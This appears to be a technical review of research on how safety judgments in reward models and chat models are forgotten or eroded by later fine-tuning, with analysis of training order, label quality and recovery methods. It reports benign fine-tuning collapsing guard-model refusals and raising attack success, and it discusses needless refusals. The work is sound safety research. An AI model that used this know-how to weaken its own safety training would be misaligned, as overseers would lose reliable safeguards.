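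The learning-rate results partly fit the idea that forgetting depends on how wide a minimum the first stage reaches and how far the second stage moves the weights. A higher rate in the second stage, which normally moves the weights further, caused more forgetting. A higher rate in the first stage reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, as expected if higher rates lead to wider minima, but increased it for ToxiGenQA. The researchers suspect that ToxiGenQA training had not converged at the lowest rate, where accuracy was only 73%. If so, the model had learned less at that rate and had less to forget.

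### Quick recovery and uneven loss

Ung and colleagues added a third stage that retrained the model on a random 5% of the safety data, about 112 examples for BBQ or ToxiGenQA. This restored safety accuracy almost to its original level, with a small loss of capability. Five optimisation steps on the full safety dataset had a similar effect. A late safety stage can therefore be short, at least when the model has learned the same task before. An alternative is replay, which mixes old safety data into the capability stage to try to prevent the loss.

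The average loss also hid differences between demographic groups. The researchers define biased forgetting as the forgetting for one group minus the forgetting for the task as a whole:

BiasedForgetting(A, g) = Forgetting(A, g) − Forgetting(A)

After each of the three capability tasks, ToxiGenQA accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims. When the second task was CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on these statements fell by about 48 points, compared with 38 overall, a biased forgetting of 10.09 points. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst-affected of nine categories, with a maximum biased forgetting of 2.10 to 4.52 points.

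These maxima may exaggerate the differences between groups, because the worst of 13 groups will look worse than average even if the true losses are equal, and ToxiGenQA has only about 340 test statements per group. The repeated result for one group is more convincing than any single gap, though the three runs share a first stage and a test set. The same subtraction works for a reward model if categories of harm replace demographic groups.

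### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

A guard model is a language model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually to filter them for another model. This task is closer to a reward model's than answering science questions is. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on general instruction-following data with no harmful content, and measured how often the models refused harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning.

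IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of the prompts to refusing none. All its later outputs were what the researchers call ambiguous, neither a refusal nor harmful help. The refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% for WildGuard and rose from 5% to 15% for Meta's LlamaGuard.

These percentages come from only 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three. The refusal counts also rely on keyword matching, which suits a chatbot better than a classifier. A guard model can do its job by printing "unsafe", and 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs were already ambiguous before any fine-tuning.

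Granite Guardian's collapse may have affected more than its safety judgment. The distance between its average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. If the model represents every prompt in nearly the same way, it has probably stopped working as a language model. Hossain and colleagues instead argue that guard models are efficient but brittle because they concentrate their safety knowledge in a few directions, but one complete collapse among three models is weak evidence for that. With a training penalty that protected those directions, Granite Guardian had a refusal rate of 75%, so the new data did not make the collapse unavoidable.

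The WildGuard results are more informative because they include a larger test. On four benchmarks of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The change again varied by category, with success rising from 10% to 40% on malware and hacking requests but falling from 10% to zero on fraud. WildGuard's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each class, stayed about the same (0.97 before, 1.01 after). The model apparently still distinguished the two kinds of prompt but acted on the distinction less often.

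### A refusal signal that survives

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct extra safety training until neither produced an unsafe answer on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned both on harmless instruction data. After 100 of these harmless examples, the versions that had trained on about 10,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers to 59.6% (Llama) and 67.5% (Qwen) of the requests.

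General ability fell less than safety did, though the gap varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama dropped from 63.1% to 47.2%, a serious loss. Qwen dropped only from 73.7% to 68.7%, so its loss was more clearly concentrated in safety.

Using roughly 40 times as much safety data before the same fine-tuning lowered the rate of unsafe answers by only 26 percentage points in one model and 5 in the other. Versions trained on 256 safety examples gave unsafe answers to 85.7% (Llama) and 72.4% (Qwen) of the requests after fine-tuning.

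To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the top-scoring word that would begin a refusal with the top-scoring word that would begin compliance. In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal word scored higher in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. The researchers conclude that the model still represents harm but no longer routes that representation to a refusal.

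Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of word, so copying that state would transfer the refusal whatever had gone wrong earlier.

The recovery results support the routing account better. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut Llama's unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is dangerous, so most of that knowledge must have survived, but they could teach it to refuse too readily. Scores on general benchmarks stayed broadly stable after recovery, but these benchmarks ask about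 science and reading, so they are a poor test for needless refusals.

Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, but in a different way from the earlier group, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They found that safety training made the loss on refusals about 100 times flatter across most layers, yet refusals were still easy to undo. Their measure was the empirical Fisher matrix, built from the gradients of the log-probability of each refusal. When a model already gives a refusal a probability near 1, those gradients are near zero, so the matrix looks flat whatever the shape of the loss further away. After fine-tuning, the measure rose 11.2-fold for refusals in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. That rise could equally be an effect of losing the refusals or a cause.

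In reward models, too, a flat loss may mean only that the margins are large. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m)σ(−m), which falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.10 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Margins also take much less compute to record than curvature.

It is unknown whether routing fails in the same way in a reward model. The scalar layer computes the score directly from the final hidden representation, so damage to the last layers would affect the score. If the earlier layers still separated harmful answers from safe ones, training on a small set of safety pairs should quickly restore the ranking. A developer who finds that the model has lost a safety judgment can try this before retraining from an older checkpoint.

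### Recipes that train safety late

Several developers train their policies for safety late in the process. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that reasons about text and images. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning first trains general capability alone, then safety, values and general capability together. Two more stages follow. The first trains the model to reason more briefly and still includes safety data, and the second trains it to use search.

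Shanghai AI Lab gives three reasons for this order. Safety tasks are often simpler than long reasoning problems, models tend to forget safety when they go on to complex tasks, and a more capable model understands risky requests better. The second reason agrees with the experiments above. The lab presents all three as observations from development and reports no reverse-order run to support them.

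The recipe also avoids the ordering problem in its reward models. It uses separate models to score safety, values and knowledge, so the safety model does not go through a later stage of knowledge training. However, the developer must decide how to weight the scores.

*CoSMo-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-stage order and reports that its ablations, runs with one component changed, confirm the need for staging. But the relevant ablation compares training on images and then text, text and then images, and both together. On MSSBench, a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe situations, the joint version handled 55.3% of the unsafe cases correctly, against 23.3% for images first and 32.0% for text first. It also accepted fewer of the safe requests, 86.5% against 98.2% and 96.0%. The joint version had the best average, so the experiment favours mixing images and text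 over staging them, but it doesn't test the order of safety and capability training.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict form of late safety training in a language model with 688 billion parameters. Every stage of reinforcement learning combines instruction following, human preferences and tool use, and later stages add safety. By then, the model has already seen safety examples, which make up about 0.9% of its supervised fine-tuning data. SK Telecom reports that training one capability alone often made the model exploit that capability's reward and get worse at whatever the stage left out. This supports mixing capabilities but does not explain why safety should be added late.

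*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, recommends a different order, with supervised fine-tuning first, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Verma argues that supervised training is more stable and uses fewer resources than reinforcement learning, and that a model must produce some good attempts before it can learn from rewards. As evidence, Verma describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. This supports putting supervised training before reinforcement learning, but offers little evidence about where preference tuning belongs, and Verma often skips that stage.

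If a developer's safety examples are mostly in the preference data, running reinforcement learning after preference training puts safety before capability. That was the worse order for safety in all nine of the Llama 2 comparisons. The harm is not inevitable. Reinforcement learning after DPO barely changed the safety accuracy of reward models built on Tulu 3, though these models were then trained on preference data, which may have repaired some of the damage.

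None of the four recipes includes a comparison of safety training before and after capability training. A developer can make that comparison with modest compute by training three versions of a reward model from one checkpoint on the same pairs: safety first, capability first, and everything mixed in a single stage. Each version needs several seeds and the same number of passes through the data. The test pairs should cover needed and needless refusals separately, because a final safety stage could improve the model's judgments of needed refusals while worsening its judgments of needless ones. If the mixed version does as well as the better of the two orders, separate stages add a risk of forgetting for no benefit.

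## Placing harmlessness before or after helpfulness

A preference for helpful answers often conflicts with a preference for safe ones, whereas a preference for correct code rarely does. For example, if a user asks for a toxic gas recipe, an answer that works is helpful but unsafe. If a developer trains on harmlessness and helpfulness in separate stages, the second stage may therefore teach the opposite of the first.

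### Both orders on the same data

Bhandari and colleagues tested both orders in a language model trained with DPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These held 84 million parameters, about 1% of the model. Each run had two stages, with one pass through the data in each. The researchers used four pairs of objectives:

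- Harmlessness and helpfulness in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, with up to 9,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs for each objective.
- The same two objectives in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, in the same amounts.
- Verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, with about 2,000 training pairs each.
- Instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback, with 7,000 training pairs each.

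Their accuracy figures measure movement towards the chosen answer since the original model, so 50% is neutral. The table gives the results for HH-RLHF.

| Order | Harmless, after stage 1 | Helpful, after stage 1 | Harmless, after stage 2 | Helpful, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness first | 67.0 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Helpfulness first | 41.1 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |

Whichever objective was trained first declined during the second stage, helpfulness by 10.7 points and harmlessness by 5.6. In the question-answering experiments with Llama 2, however, the safety task always declined more.

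The two training orders produced similar final models. Training harmlessness first gave better results on both objectives, by 1.7 points on harmlessness and 2.4 on helpfulness. The harmlessness result is surprising because one might expect each order to favour the objective trained last.

These gaps are too small to rank the two orders. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing the final models on the same pairs makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but if they disagreed on 200 of the 1,000, it would still have a standard error of 1.4 points. These errors reflect only the choice of test pairs. Bhandari and colleagues ran each order with a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the gap would change if they repeated the training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness first was also slightly ahead on both objectives (95.9% and 58.7%,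 against 95.4% and 57.4%). Four small leads in the same direction justify repeating the experiment with more seeds before choosing an order.

The drops within each run are better supported, because a loss of 10.7 points is far too large to come from the choice of test pairs.

### Conflict or forgetting?

After one stage of harmlessness training, the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs was 38.1%, below the 50% expected from chance. Harmlessness training had pushed the model away from the helpful answers. This cannot be forgetting in the usual sense, because the model had not yet trained on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs.

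The table below uses the published figures to compare this push with the later loss. It shows how much training on each objective changed the average margin on the other, first when that training started from the original model and then when it was the second stage.

| Objective trained | Margin measured on | Change from the original model | Change as second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.36 | −0.22 |
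| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +1.32 | +2.86 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | Instruction following | +6.15 | +6.92 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | Honesty | +7.47 | +7.78 |

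On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about half a point whether or not the model had learned helpfulness first. Most of the apparent forgetting there is a drop that the harmlessness data causes in either order. This also explains why the two orders ended so close together, since order has little effect if each stage raises and lowers the margins by roughly the same amounts wherever it comes.

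Coherence is the clearest case of real forgetting among the eight. Verbosity training barely changed the coherence margin at the start but removed about a fifth of it once the model had learned coherence.

A developer's response should depend on whether the model is forgetting earlier training or the two datasets disagree. Mixing first-stage pairs into the second stage can reduce forgetting, but it only sets a compromise between datasets that disagree.

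Part of the regularity in this table may arise because DPO resets its reference model at the start of each stage, which gives all pairs equal initial weight. In a scalar reward model, the helpfulness pairs whose reward margins harmlessness training had pushed below zero would start the next stage with the most weight, so the second stage would correct those errors most strongly. Order could therefore matter more in a scalar reward model than it did in this experiment.

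### Signal strength

On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless accuracy was 95.6% after the harmlessness stage and 95.9% after the helpfulness stage that followed. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this stability to signal strength, meaning how large a margin the training data for an objective produces. With the same training settings, the harmlessness stage produced an average margin of 14.07 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.93 on HH-RLHF. Margins are logarithmic, so training multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 10²⁰ on a typical PKU-SafeRLHF pair, compared with about 20 on a typical HH-RLHF pair.

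The datasets differ in what "chosen" means. Many harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF compare a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The contrast is much less clear in HH-RLHF's pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes asking crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. The other reply was treated as the "harmless" one, even if it was also harmful.

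Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of these chosen conversations, a tenth of the total. In only 11.8% did the model respond acceptably, by refusing or explaining why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned the same dataset and removed 903 of 2,307 pairs from one harmlessness subset as toxic, compared with 18 of 2,341 from the matching helpfulness subset.

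HH-RLHF's labels are also less consistent than PKU-SafeRLHF's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 82% to 88% between different groups of annotators and GPT-4. These figures probably overstate the labels' consistency, since the annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding.

These problems change the meaning of the 5.6-point fall in harmless accuracy on HH-RLHF. Suppose the chosen answer to a dangerous request is a string of punctuation and the rejected answer is a mild insult. A model that learns from helpfulness data to avoid meaningless answers may then prefer the insult, which counts as a loss of harmlessness. Some of the 5.6 points could be losses of this kind, which matter much less than a reversed judgment about a recipe for toxic gas.

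Signal strength cannot fully explain the PKU-SafeRLHF result, though. A strong signal might help preserve the harmlessness margin during later training, but it doesn't explain why the margin grew from 14.07 to 16.93. Helpfulness training on this dataset also raised harmless accuracy from 50% to 73.5% in a model that had not been trained on harmlessness. The dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness labels often agree, so helpfulness training reinforced what the model had learned in the harmlessness stage.

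Ji and colleagues had annotators judge each pair of answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators judged the warning both more helpful and more harmless. In another example, a user wants to break into a government database, and both answers are unsafe. Annotators judged the more detailed answer more helpful but less harmless. Training on either objective will help the other when the two judgments agree, as in the first example, and hurt it when they conflict, as in the second.

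A better test of strength would combine a strong first objective with a second that opposes it. Training on verbosity and then coherence comes closest. The verbosity margin was 4.05 after the first stage, and coherence training reduced it by 0.27, or 7%. Helpfulness training on HH-RLHF reduced the harmlessness margin by a similar amount, 0.22, but that was 24% of a much smaller margin. A strong signal seems to protect the average margin. It protected accuracy less, which fell by 6.0 points for verbosity and 5.6 for harmlessness, presumably because pairs with margins near zero are just as easy to reverse however large the average is.

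### When the second stage helps

On UltraFeedback, instruction-following accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.8% after honesty training, and its margin rose from 8.2 to 15.1. When honesty training came first, honesty accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1% after instruction-following training. Training on instruction following alone brought honesty accuracy to 84.3%. For this model, the two objectives were nearly the same task, and the second stage worked like further training on the first.

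The gain of about 2 points in accuracy is a better guide than the near-doubling of the margin to what compatible data might add to a reward model. Because DPO resets its reference, the second stage pushes the responses in a pair apart again even if the first stage has already separated them. In a scalar reward model, by contrast, a pair with a margin of 8 has a weight of only 0.0003, so more training on it would change very little. The UltraFeedback runs also took 875 optimisation steps per stage, against about 281 for the other two large datasets, so their margins are not comparable measures of signal strength.

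### What the averages hid

After the harmlessness stage on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23, which would look like an improvement on its own, but helpful accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Margins must have risen sharply on some pairs, while more pairs than before had negative margins. This would be expected if the helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree on some pairs and conflict on others, as in the bribery and database examples.

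Bhandari and colleagues also measured how individual test pairs changed between the two stages. They used a different margin here, the model's average log-probability per token for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. This margin requires no reference model, and averaging per token keeps an answer from scoring lower just because it is longer. They sorted the pairs by their margin after stage 1, split them into quarters, and averaged the change in each quarter. In the table, a positive number means that the first objective's margin grew in the second stage.

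| First objective, then second | Mean change | Pairs that gained | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful (HH-RLHF) | −0.013 | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| Helpful, harmless (HH-RLHF) | −0.042 | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| Verbosity, coherence | +0.023 | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| Coherence, verbosity | +0.004 | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| Harmless, helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | +0.080 | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
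| Helpful, harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | +0.024 | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| Instruction following, honesty | +0.314 | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| Honesty, instruction following | +0.332 | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

In the coherence row, the average margin barely changed even though 57% of the pairs lost margin. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced margins most for the helpfulness pairs on which the model had been most confident, while on UltraFeedback the most confident pairs gained the most.

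Large losses in the highest quarter may be less dangerous than smaller losses elsewhere, because those pairs have the most margin to spare and many will keep their ranking. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the losses were concentrated in the two lowest quarters, where a small change is more likely to flip a ranking. Quartile means cannot show how many pairs flipped, so a developer has to count flips separately.

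These results also call for some care because the pairs are sorted by the model's own probabilities. A pair may be in the highest quarter because Llama already preferred the chosen answer before any DPO. When pairs that start low rise and pairs that start high fall, as with coherence, some of the change may be regression to the mean, because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Regression to the mean cannot explain the PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback results, where the highest pairs moved further up.

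The two kinds of margin can move in opposite directions. Most verbosity pairs improved during coherence training by the per-token measure, but accuracy relative to the original model fell. The more verbose answer is usually longer, so the result depends on whether the measure sums or averages log-probabilities. Scalar reward models don't have this problem because they give one score to the whole answer.

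### Do the gradients conflict?

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second stage directly undoes the first. At intervals during stage 2, they computed the gradient for the current objective and the gradient for the earlier one, using a fixed batch of earlier pairs, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 would mean that the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small step that lowers the new loss raises the old one. A cosine of zero means that the gradients are orthogonal, and a very small step on the new objective leaves the old loss unchanged.

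The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs. The change in the adapter (the matrices that LoRA adds) during stage 2 was also nearly orthogonal to the adapter from stage 1. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. They suggest indirect drift or an imbalance between strong and weak signals instead.

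The near-orthogonality of these gradients is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradients have 84 million dimensions, one for each trainable parameter, and the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.0001 here. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. If safety depends on d sensitive directions out of n, the component of a random step of length 1 along those directions has a squared length of only about d/n. With 100 sensitive directions and 84 million parameters, that is about one part in a million.

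Gradients from small batches have a systematic part but also contain a lot of noise, which pulls the measured cosine between them towards zero. Suppose the systematic part accounts for a tenth of each gradient's length, and the rest is unrelated noise. If the systematic parts for two objectives were strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.7, the measured cosine would be 0.1 × 0.1 × −0.7 = −0.007, the same as the value for harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF.

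Training on either UltraFeedback objective greatly improved the other, so their gradients should point in similar directions, but the measured cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. Because the test failed to detect this cooperation, it is unlikely to detect conflict. Measuring the cosine between two batches from the same objective as well would provide a reference for how high the figure can go.

We learn almost nothing from the adapter comparison, because it mostly compared the stage 2 update with random numbers. LoRA starts half of its matrices at random values, and with the usual settings those values alone have a length of about 48.9. The stage 1 adapter had a length between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, whatever the dataset. The researchers could instead have compared the stage 2 update with the change that stage 1 made.

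Even a truly orthogonal step, which has no first-order effect on the earlier loss, can raise that loss if it curves sharply upward along the step. The curvature bound from the Llama 2 experiments already allows for this. Springer and colleagues add that training can turn towards the sensitive directions as it proceeds.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The old loss is 100b², so it is sensitive only to b. The new loss is −a − ab. Its gradient initially lies entirely along a, orthogonal to the sensitive direction, but as a grows, increasing b also lowers the new loss. After training for times of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the old loss is about 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.65, so each doubling of the training time multiplies it by about 16. Springer and colleagues derive this fourth-power growth for early training when the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions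 but later gradients have a component along them.

It is unknown whether this happened in Bhandari and colleagues' runs. The theory assumes that the model begins at an optimum for the earlier skill, which a single pass over noisy HH-RLHF pairs is unlikely to reach. Springer and colleagues also tested a score for the overlap between a fine-tuning update and the sensitive directions. The score distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the safe ones in full fine-tuning, but it showed no clear relationship with harm under LoRA, which Bhandari and colleagues used.

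Guo and colleagues found that a few training examples with conflicting gradients are enough to break a chat model's safety, but that safety also breaks without them, so conflict is one of several causes. It still seems the simplest explanation for HH-RLHF, because harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by the same amount even when there was no earlier helpfulness stage to disturb.

### The same conflict in scalar reward models

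No published experiment seems to train a scalar reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders. Several studies train scalar models on one objective or on both together, which at least shows whether the two objectives conflict.

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of HH-RLHF data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other, so the conflict also arises outside DPO. Larger models handled mixtures better. Increasing the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

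Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, also used HH-RLHF. They trained 54 scalar reward models from six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with three seeds for each setting. Their tests included RewardBench prompts that a model should refuse, and harmless prompts that only sound alarming. The table gives the average accuracy.

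| Training data | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Harmless but alarming requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 95.8 | 99.0 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.2 | 18.7 | 91.4 |
| Both | 41.6 | 87.0 | 63.9 |

The model trained only on harmlessness almost always preferred a refusal, even when none was needed. The mixed model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, kept most of its judgments about offensive requests but ranked responses to dangerous requests correctly less than half the time. This may be partly because roughly 73% of HH-RLHF is helpfulness data. Even when the mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models.

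These results show the two extremes between which a sequentially trained model could move, but not what happens when one objective follows the other. Ending with a long helpfulness stage could move the model towards the second row, and ending with a long harmlessness stage could move it towards the first.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed one. The two transfers tended to push accuracy in opposite directions on safety tests but showed little pattern on helpfulness tests. These results are more direct evidence of conflict than the gradient cosines, although they come from much smaller models. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs,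 mixing the objectives lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the 135-million-parameter model and only about 1 point in the largest.

Some of the tension also comes from how Anthropic collected the data. Workers continued each helpfulness conversation from the better answer and each harmlessness conversation from the worse one. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. PKU-SafeRLHF also shows that the conflict is not inherent to the two goals. Still, *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, found that the strongest models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

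### Telling the cases apart in advance

If a dataset labels the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, the developer can first count how often the two labels agree. Frequent agreement suggests that the second stage will help overall, but accuracy on the conflicting pairs needs to be measured separately because it can fall while the average rises. This count isn't possible with HH-RLHF, since fewer than 1% of the prompts appear in both halves. The developer can instead read a few hundred of the preferred answers in the harmlessness set and record how many are actually safe.

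Next, the developer runs a pilot, training one reward model on each dataset alone from the same starting checkpoint and testing each model on both sets of pairs. If a model's accuracy on the objective it wasn't trained on is below 50%, the datasets conflict, as in HH-RLHF. If that accuracy is well above the starting level, the datasets reinforce each other, as in UltraFeedback. In all eight of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the average effect on the other objective's margin had the same sign in both stages.

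Dividing that effect by the margin gained from training on the first objective gives a rough forecast of how much of that margin will be lost. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the forecast and the actual loss were both 69%. For harmlessness, the forecast was 39% and the actual loss was 24%, and for verbosity they were 9% and 7%. The method fails for coherence, where it predicted a loss of about 1% but the actual loss was 22%. A single-stage pilot can reveal conflict, but detecting forgetting requires running both stages. All these figures come from DPO, so the forecasts will probably be less accurate for a scalar reward model.

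If the pilot shows a conflict between the objectives, changing the order will not resolve it, and the developer may do better to separate them. Ji and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The harm model learned from safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, so a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Policies trained with both models improved more on harmlessness than policies trained on a single combined preference. Their win rates over their starting models were 92.5% compared with 86.8% in the most favourable case, and 86.5% compared with 86.1% in the least favourable. The two sets of policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the separate scores may not explain all of the difference.

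## Ordering preference data by quality and difficulty

For any training objective, preference pairs differ in how reliable their labels are and how hard they are to rank. A noisy-to-clean order starts with a large set of pairs with doubtful labels and ends with a smaller set with trusted labels. An easy-to-hard order starts with pairs in which one answer is clearly better and ends with pairs whose answers are close in quality.

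Ordering by quality and ordering by difficulty can run in opposite directions, though people often confuse them. Raters make most of their mistakes on close calls, so an easy-to-hard order tends to run from clean labels to noisy ones. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and one answer names the combinations to avoid while the other refuses. The first answer is better, but raters may disagree. This pair would come near the start of training in a noisy-to-clean order and near the end in an easy-to-hard one.

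### From noisy to clean labels

Cohere trained the reward model for Command A in a noisy-to-clean order:

| | Broad stage | Clean stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 4 million | about 350,000 |
| Source of labels | an ensemble of reward models | strength of human preference, model ensembles, or fixed values for gold-standard pairs |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

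Cohere chose two stages because its reward models memorised their data, and their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same pairs. The broad stage therefore lasts a single pass. Placing the trusted pairs last can give them extra influence without repeating them. Cohere gives no figures for the collapse. The collapse may depend on the data and settings, since extra passes sharply lowered safety accuracy in one of Malik and colleagues' reward models but not in another.

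The labels are soft, meaning that each one is a probability q that the first answer is better. The loss becomes

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

which is lowest when σ(m) = q, or m = ln[q/(1 − q)]. An ordinary label has q = 1 and always pushes the margin up, whereas a soft label gives the margin a target. Cohere's gold-standard pairs have a label of 0.999, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9. Gold-standard ties have a label of 0.5 and a target of zero.

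Soft labels can weaken a safety judgment without reversing it. Suppose raters only slightly preferred the refusal to the toxic-gas recipe, so the pair was labelled 0.6. Training would pull its margin towards 0.41, even if an earlier stage had raised it to 2. With β = 0.1 and a policy that initially refuses 10% of the time, the fully trained policy would still supply the recipe about 13% of the time. Pairs with clearly dangerous requests should therefore have a label near 1, however strongly or weakly raters prefer the refusal.

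Cohere also moves a pair from the clean stage to the broad one when an ensemble's label contradicts the human annotation. This keeps doubtful labels away from the end of training, but it may remove many borderline safety pairs from the clean stage, because people and models are especially likely to disagree on them. Those pairs may also lose their human labels, since the broad stage takes its labels from reward models. If the ensemble wrongly prefers refusals to useful answers about household cleaners, the rule would move the pairs that could correct this error. A developer who copies the rule should count how many safety pairs it moves and have people review them.

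The clean stage can also change the weights more than its low learning rate suggests. If both batch sizes count pairs in the same way and each stage lasts one pass, the broad stage makes about 3,900 updates and the clean stage about 21,900. Multiplying updates by peak learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move. By this measure, the clean stage can move them about two-fifths as far as the broad stage, enough to change earlier judgments.

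Cohere reports 92.7% accuracy on RewardBench for the finished model, but no comparison with the reverse order or a single mixed stage. Cohere's closest evidence about forgetting comes from a code model that was fine-tuned on a broad dataset and then on a small, high-quality one. The second stage improved its main benchmarks, with negligible losses on tasks that appeared only in the broad set. This is encouraging, but both sets contained only coding data, so the later one was unlikely to contradict the earlier one.

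### Where the safety pairs go

If all the safety pairs are in the broad stage, the reward model is trained on them once, with machine-made labels, and then goes through thousands of updates without them. This resembles the order that was worse for safety in the Llama 2 experiments. If all the safety pairs are in the clean stage, no later stage can erode what the model learns from them, but training on them has to correct any errors learned in the broad stage, at a peak learning rate 13 times lower.

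How much needs correcting depends on the kind of label noise. If 20% of the labels for a type of request are wrong at random, the best-fitting margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, which still has the right sign. If most of those labels are wrong in the same direction, the reward model learns the opposite judgment in the broad stage.

Correctly labelled pairs can also be useless for safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in two popular datasets. The model rated 82% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87% of the rejected answers in a single-turn part of HH-RLHF safe. Together with the paper's other figures, this means that at least 80% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two unsafe answers, and at least 80% of the HH-RLHF pairs compare two safe ones. Only 12% of all pairs had a safe chosen answer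 and an unsafe rejected one. A few pairs were plainly the wrong way round, such as an HH-RLHF pair that ranked "Sure, what's your question?" above a refusal to give out a senator's home address.

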